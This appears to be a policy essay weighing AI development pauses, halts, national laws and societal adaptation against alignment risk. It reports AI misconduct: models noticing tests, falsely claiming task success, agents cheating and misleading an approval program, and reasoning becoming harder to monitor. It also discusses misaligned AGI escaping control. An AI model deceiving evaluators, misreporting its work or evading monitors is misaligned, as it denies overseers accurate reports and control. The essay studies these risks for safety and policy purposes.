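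It is also hard to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose that ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the system can tell when someone is testing it, all ten will miss it 30% of the time. Someone who assumed independence would greatly underestimate the danger, even if they knew each test's miss rate.

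Bowkis and colleagues expect using AIs as researchers to make these problems worse, even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage anything. Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. They may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. If developers train these AIs to win human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Current models already misreport their work on impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

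Developers could train automated researchers on tasks that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks that people can't. They could also break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check, but this doesn't yet solve the problem of shared errors. Extra time would help people finish the research that both approaches need.

A plan that alignment researchers at Anthropic published in 2025 relies on repeated attempts. They would audit a model in several ways during training. If they found signs of misalignment, they would rewind training, change something and try again until the model appeared well aligned. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans.

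How much developers can trust the final model depends on how good the audits are. Suppose that half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, that the audits catch 90% of these, and that aligned models always pass. About 9% of the models that pass are then misaligned. Now suppose that with a more capable generation, 90% of attempts produce a misaligned model and the audits catch only half of these. Then 82% of the models that pass are misaligned. In both cases 55% of attempts pass, so the developers couldn't tell from the pass rate which case they were in. Extra time would help them if they used it to improve the audits, but not if they only made more attempts.

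Chen and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so testing a single fix would take far longer than half an hour. The researchers also didn't test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They worry that alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

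A monitoring program that read the agents' actions and written reasoning found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved its proposals. None of the winning methods came from cheating. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, though, and some had written down what they were planning.

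This kind of monitoring may not keep working. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. If the trend continues, researchers will find it harder to check their AI assistants just as they start to depend on them. That is a reason to use some of the extra time now, while researchers can still learn a lot from what models write, instead of saving all of it for a late pause.

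### What companies do with the time

Amodei wrote that the stakes are too high for pacing AI development to be "an empty exercise". According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for alignment, testing, more careful operations, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Whether the time goes to this work depends on where companies put their staff and compute.

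Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 40 of them work on alignment. If it stops training for a year and everyone stays in the same job, the pause yields 40 person-years of alignment research. The other 960 can spend the year improving algorithms and preparing the next training run. If the company moves 310 of them to alignment, it gets the same amount of alignment research in six weeks. The newcomers would be less productive at first, and adding people doesn't speed up work on some problems. But a company that finds every week of delay expensive could often achieve more by reassigning people than by pausing for longer.

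The leading companies seem to start with a small share of their staff on safety. Olson counted only about 3% of staff at four of them working full-time on it, though Anthropic has since moved more people to safety and security. Not all safety work is alignment research. OpenAI's search for security weaknesses during its September pause was urgent and made its later training runs safer, but it did little to show how to align a system more capable than people.

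Alignment researchers also need compute for their experiments. A company that postpones a large training run frees many GPUs, which it can use for alignment research, improving its existing models or serving customers. Companies can easily break promises to use compute for alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he left OpenAI that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

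A company that announces a six-week pause could make such promises easier to check by stating how many people and GPUs it will move to alignment, and for how long, and letting METR report afterwards whether it followed through.

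## What could remove the deadline instead of postponing it?

If aligning a superintelligence takes many years, the leading companies can't hold off the danger long enough on their own, however well they use a pause. Someone also has to stop less careful developers, or society has to be able to survive the systems they build. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would use an aligned AGI to stop them, but nobody has one. Governments could instead enforce a worldwide halt or pass laws that bind every developer in their territory. Societies could also prepare to withstand dangerous AI after it spreads.

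### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with the alignment-first argument, worked mainly on alignment for most of its first two decades. In mid-2023 it began to move towards policy and public communication, and it announced the change in early 2024. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI until it did.

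In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team says it wants governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions they would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would then use the switch to halt development until researchers had good reason to think it could resume without a catastrophe, which the team thinks could take decades. The team argues that people who disagree about whether to halt development should still agree that humanity needs the ability to do so.

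On this view, a short delay can be valuable even if alignment researchers learn nothing during it. Suppose governments need three years to build an Off Switch and AGI is two and a half years away. A six-month delay would be just long enough, provided governments were already working on the switch. Companies can also make a halt easier by protecting their weights and algorithms from theft, so that the halt has to cover fewer actors.

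The team compared a halt with three other possible futures. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. "Light touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little regulation. Under "threat of sabotage", countries develop AI slowly because they fear rivals would attack their projects. The table gives the team's rating of each risk.

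| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgements, not measurements. The first row seems to describe a successful halt, but the team admits that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy, since somebody still has to solve alignment before it ends. The threat of sabotage needs much less cooperation, but it works only while countries can see and attack each other's projects. They probably can while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but a project that fits in an ordinary office building would be much harder to find.

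### What a halt would have to limit

In November 2025 the team published a draft international agreement with more specific rules. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and let inspectors monitor it. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

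Governments could track new chips fairly easily because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading ones, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Finding the chips that buyers already own would be harder.

The limits on chips and on training support each other. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its advertised speed would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. But this protection weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in five years a run at the limit will achieve as much as a run with 243 times the compute would today. To stop it from producing a more capable model than it could today, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A single H100 could do that many in four months, so inspectors would have to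 keep track of individual chips, and companies have bought millions of them.

This is why the agreement has to restrict algorithmic research as well. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, the limit would take 30 years instead of five to fall that far. A halt that controls only compute might become very hard to enforce within a few years, while one that also slows research could last for decades. Better chips would shorten both periods unless the agreement controlled their production too.

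Limits on compute would slow research somewhat by preventing large experiments, but inspectors can't see someone working out an idea on paper. Governments have restricted ideas before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. But far more people know how to train a neural network today than knew how to build a bomb then, and textbooks explain most of the basic methods.

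The team concedes that the political will for its agreement does not exist yet. Some people would oppose the agreement even if that will existed. Amodei trained as a biologist and went into AI because he hoped it would speed up the search for treatments. A halt of several decades could delay treatments, and many people could die as a result. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing AI, which reduces this harm but doesn't remove it.

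Another objection is that the power to enforce a halt is dangerous. Somebody has to decide which research to forbid, who may keep large computers, and when the halt ends. A government could use these powers against its opponents, or refuse to give them up after the danger from AI had passed. In its own table, the team rates the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under a halt and worse under a national race to build AGI. That seems reasonable, because the winner of the race would control both the enforcement and the AGI. But the danger from enforcement grows as the limits tighten. Most people would tolerate inspections of a few thousand data centres but not searches of homes for single chips.

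### A law with a speed limit

A national law could apply the same rules to every developer in a country. No company would then have to trust its rivals, or risk an antitrust case, in order to slow down. On 30 November 2026, in the essay that announced Anthropic's six-week postponement, Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. The Japanese news site Mynavi News summarised them in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

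1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it, when they start to use it internally and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.
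4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait.
5. Models that reached certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities could block training or deployment until they did.

The law would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier. Amodei wants it to set a minimum that individual states can exceed. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

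Amodei had asked for less in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government should be able to block their deployment. Under that proposal, a company could still keep a dangerous model to itself and use it to build the next one, whereas the November principles cover training and internal use. He also wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which might call for stricter measures.

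The speed limit adds a wait to the cycle in which each model helps build its successor. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build a new generation. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 270 days. If automation cuts the 180 days to 30, the cycle still takes 120 days. However fast the research becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four cycles a year, and a 60-day wait allows about six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would allow about 26, though Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

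The wait therefore matters most when AI research is most automated, which is when people have the least time to examine each model. But it limits only the number of cycles, so each could still bring a large improvement. A company could also keep working with its previous model during the wait, or split a large improvement into steps too small to trigger the wait. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waiting periods are still "too fast". He says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

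The other principles depend on whether anyone can recognise a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators can't do this reliably, so companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also worries that companies will follow the rules without taking them seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its actual policy, and he doesn't see how a lawmaker could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't game. These are good reasons for a regulator to block models when in doubt, but weaker reasons to have no regulator, since companies would then judge the same uncertain evidence themselves and have more to gain from finding a model safe.

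### How long would a national law hold?

Defining which developers a law covers gets harder as AI becomes cheaper to develop. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out that a rule based on a fixed level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and someday perhaps individual citizens. A rule that covers only the best models of the day would be easier to enforce, but it would miss a start-up that built an older but still dangerous kind of model. Amodei's fifth principle uses levels of capability, but his law as a whole covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it might eventually fail to cover small developers.

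A national law also wouldn't bind companies in other countries. Chinese companies could eventually build AGI even if an American law left them with less to copy. Amodei would combine his law with export controls and talks with China. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that he supports three bills on chips, including a Chip Security bill, which would require exported chips to verify their location. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, which would help the United States stay ahead, but it could also make a worldwide halt easier later because a halt would need much the same technology.

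The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive regulations. This would remove the deadline within the United States for as long as Congress kept the law in force, but elsewhere only if other countries passed similar laws.

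The prospects for any law improved in November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders want to pass a bill on AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Amodei warned in June that legislation can take several years, which may be longer than the time left before AGI.

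Companies can influence which laws pass. Amodei says that winning support for his principles will be one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), liked Amodei's essay but doubts that he will follow through. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. He suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it. That would take very little effort and test the company's concern much better than another essay would.

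### Limits that rise over time

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It suggests two principles for standards that AI companies would share. The first is that standards should limit how smart a superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

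They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not remove every limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. They think the main requirement for the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

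The proposed main measure of capability is perplexity, which would be used alongside other tests. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the fragments of text that actually came next. If that mean is 0.2, the perplexity is 5, and the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely options.

A limit defined this way would be easy to calculate but hard to relate to human intelligence. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than people, although they were far worse than people at most intellectual work. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. And because the limit leaves out post-training, a company could keep its pre-trained model below it and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking or AI research. The other tests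 would have to detect this, and the proposal doesn't specify them.

The idea also doesn't specify a first limit, a regulator or a penalty. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Without enforcement, the limits would be another form of voluntary restraint. If a government made them law, they could last longer than Amodei's waiting period, because they could stop a company rather than only slow it down.

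### What companies and governments have agreed

The agreements that existed by early December were much weaker than these proposals. The main American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, is voluntary. CNA reported that officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for monitoring the models' alignment and making sure they don't gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

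These measures might have helped to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. But none of the milestones limits what a company may train or how quickly, so a company could meet every date and reach AGI just as soon. The accord could still help regulators under a later law, because auditors and internal teams would already be in place.

The United States and China agreed on even less. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue simply the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. A reporting channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and a frightening report might persuade both governments that they need to do more. But before the two could lead a halt, each would have to promise to limit its own development and be able to inspect the other's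 data centres, and neither condition has been met.

### Preparing for dangerous AI to spread

Bernardi and colleagues assume that dangerous capabilities will spread. They cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, some users remove the safeguards, and some models leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered it to researchers. Bernardi and colleagues therefore expect controls on development and access to cover less and less of the problem, and they want societies to reduce the harm that a given capability can do once people have it.

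They compare this to road safety. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths with speed limits and safety campaigns, without banning cars. For AI, they divide the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal a weapon design. The company can make the attack harder by hiding its employees' contact details. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping false documents on its servers, so the thief doesn't know which design is real.

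These measures work the same way whether the criminal uses a leading company's model or a copy running at home. But cheaper AI means more attempts. If there are ten serious attacks in the first year and the number doubles annually, there will be about 10,000 in ten years. A defence that stops 99.9% of them will let about ten through. A country can recover from ten power cuts, and will probably learn from each, but it could not recover from an attack that killed everyone. A defence against extinction risks would therefore have to be almost perfect.

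Adaptation is also less suited to a misaligned AGI than to criminals. Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control, but their example is people gradually relying more on AI to make decisions, which a society might notice and reverse. They also note that when people lose control of an AI, there may be no human user, so the threat of prison would deter nobody. Restricting the system's access to money, computers and laboratories could still help. So could repairing known weaknesses, but an AGI more capable than its opponents would look for weaknesses they hadn't found. No remedy would be possible if it killed everyone.

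MIRI's Technical Governance Team is pessimistic about defence even against human attackers, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Amodei, like Christiano, is more hopeful, and expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. Defending with AI could also work against an unaligned AGI only a little more capable than the defenders' systems, provided those systems are aligned.

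The leading companies usually discover a dangerous capability first. If their model finds serious flaws in hospital software, for example, they can help repair them before followers build a similar model. Suppose the followers are six months behind and hospitals need nine months to install the repairs. The leaders might gain the missing three months by withholding the model and keeping its methods private. The repairs would still protect hospitals from those particular attacks after the followers caught up, even if nobody had made progress on alignment.
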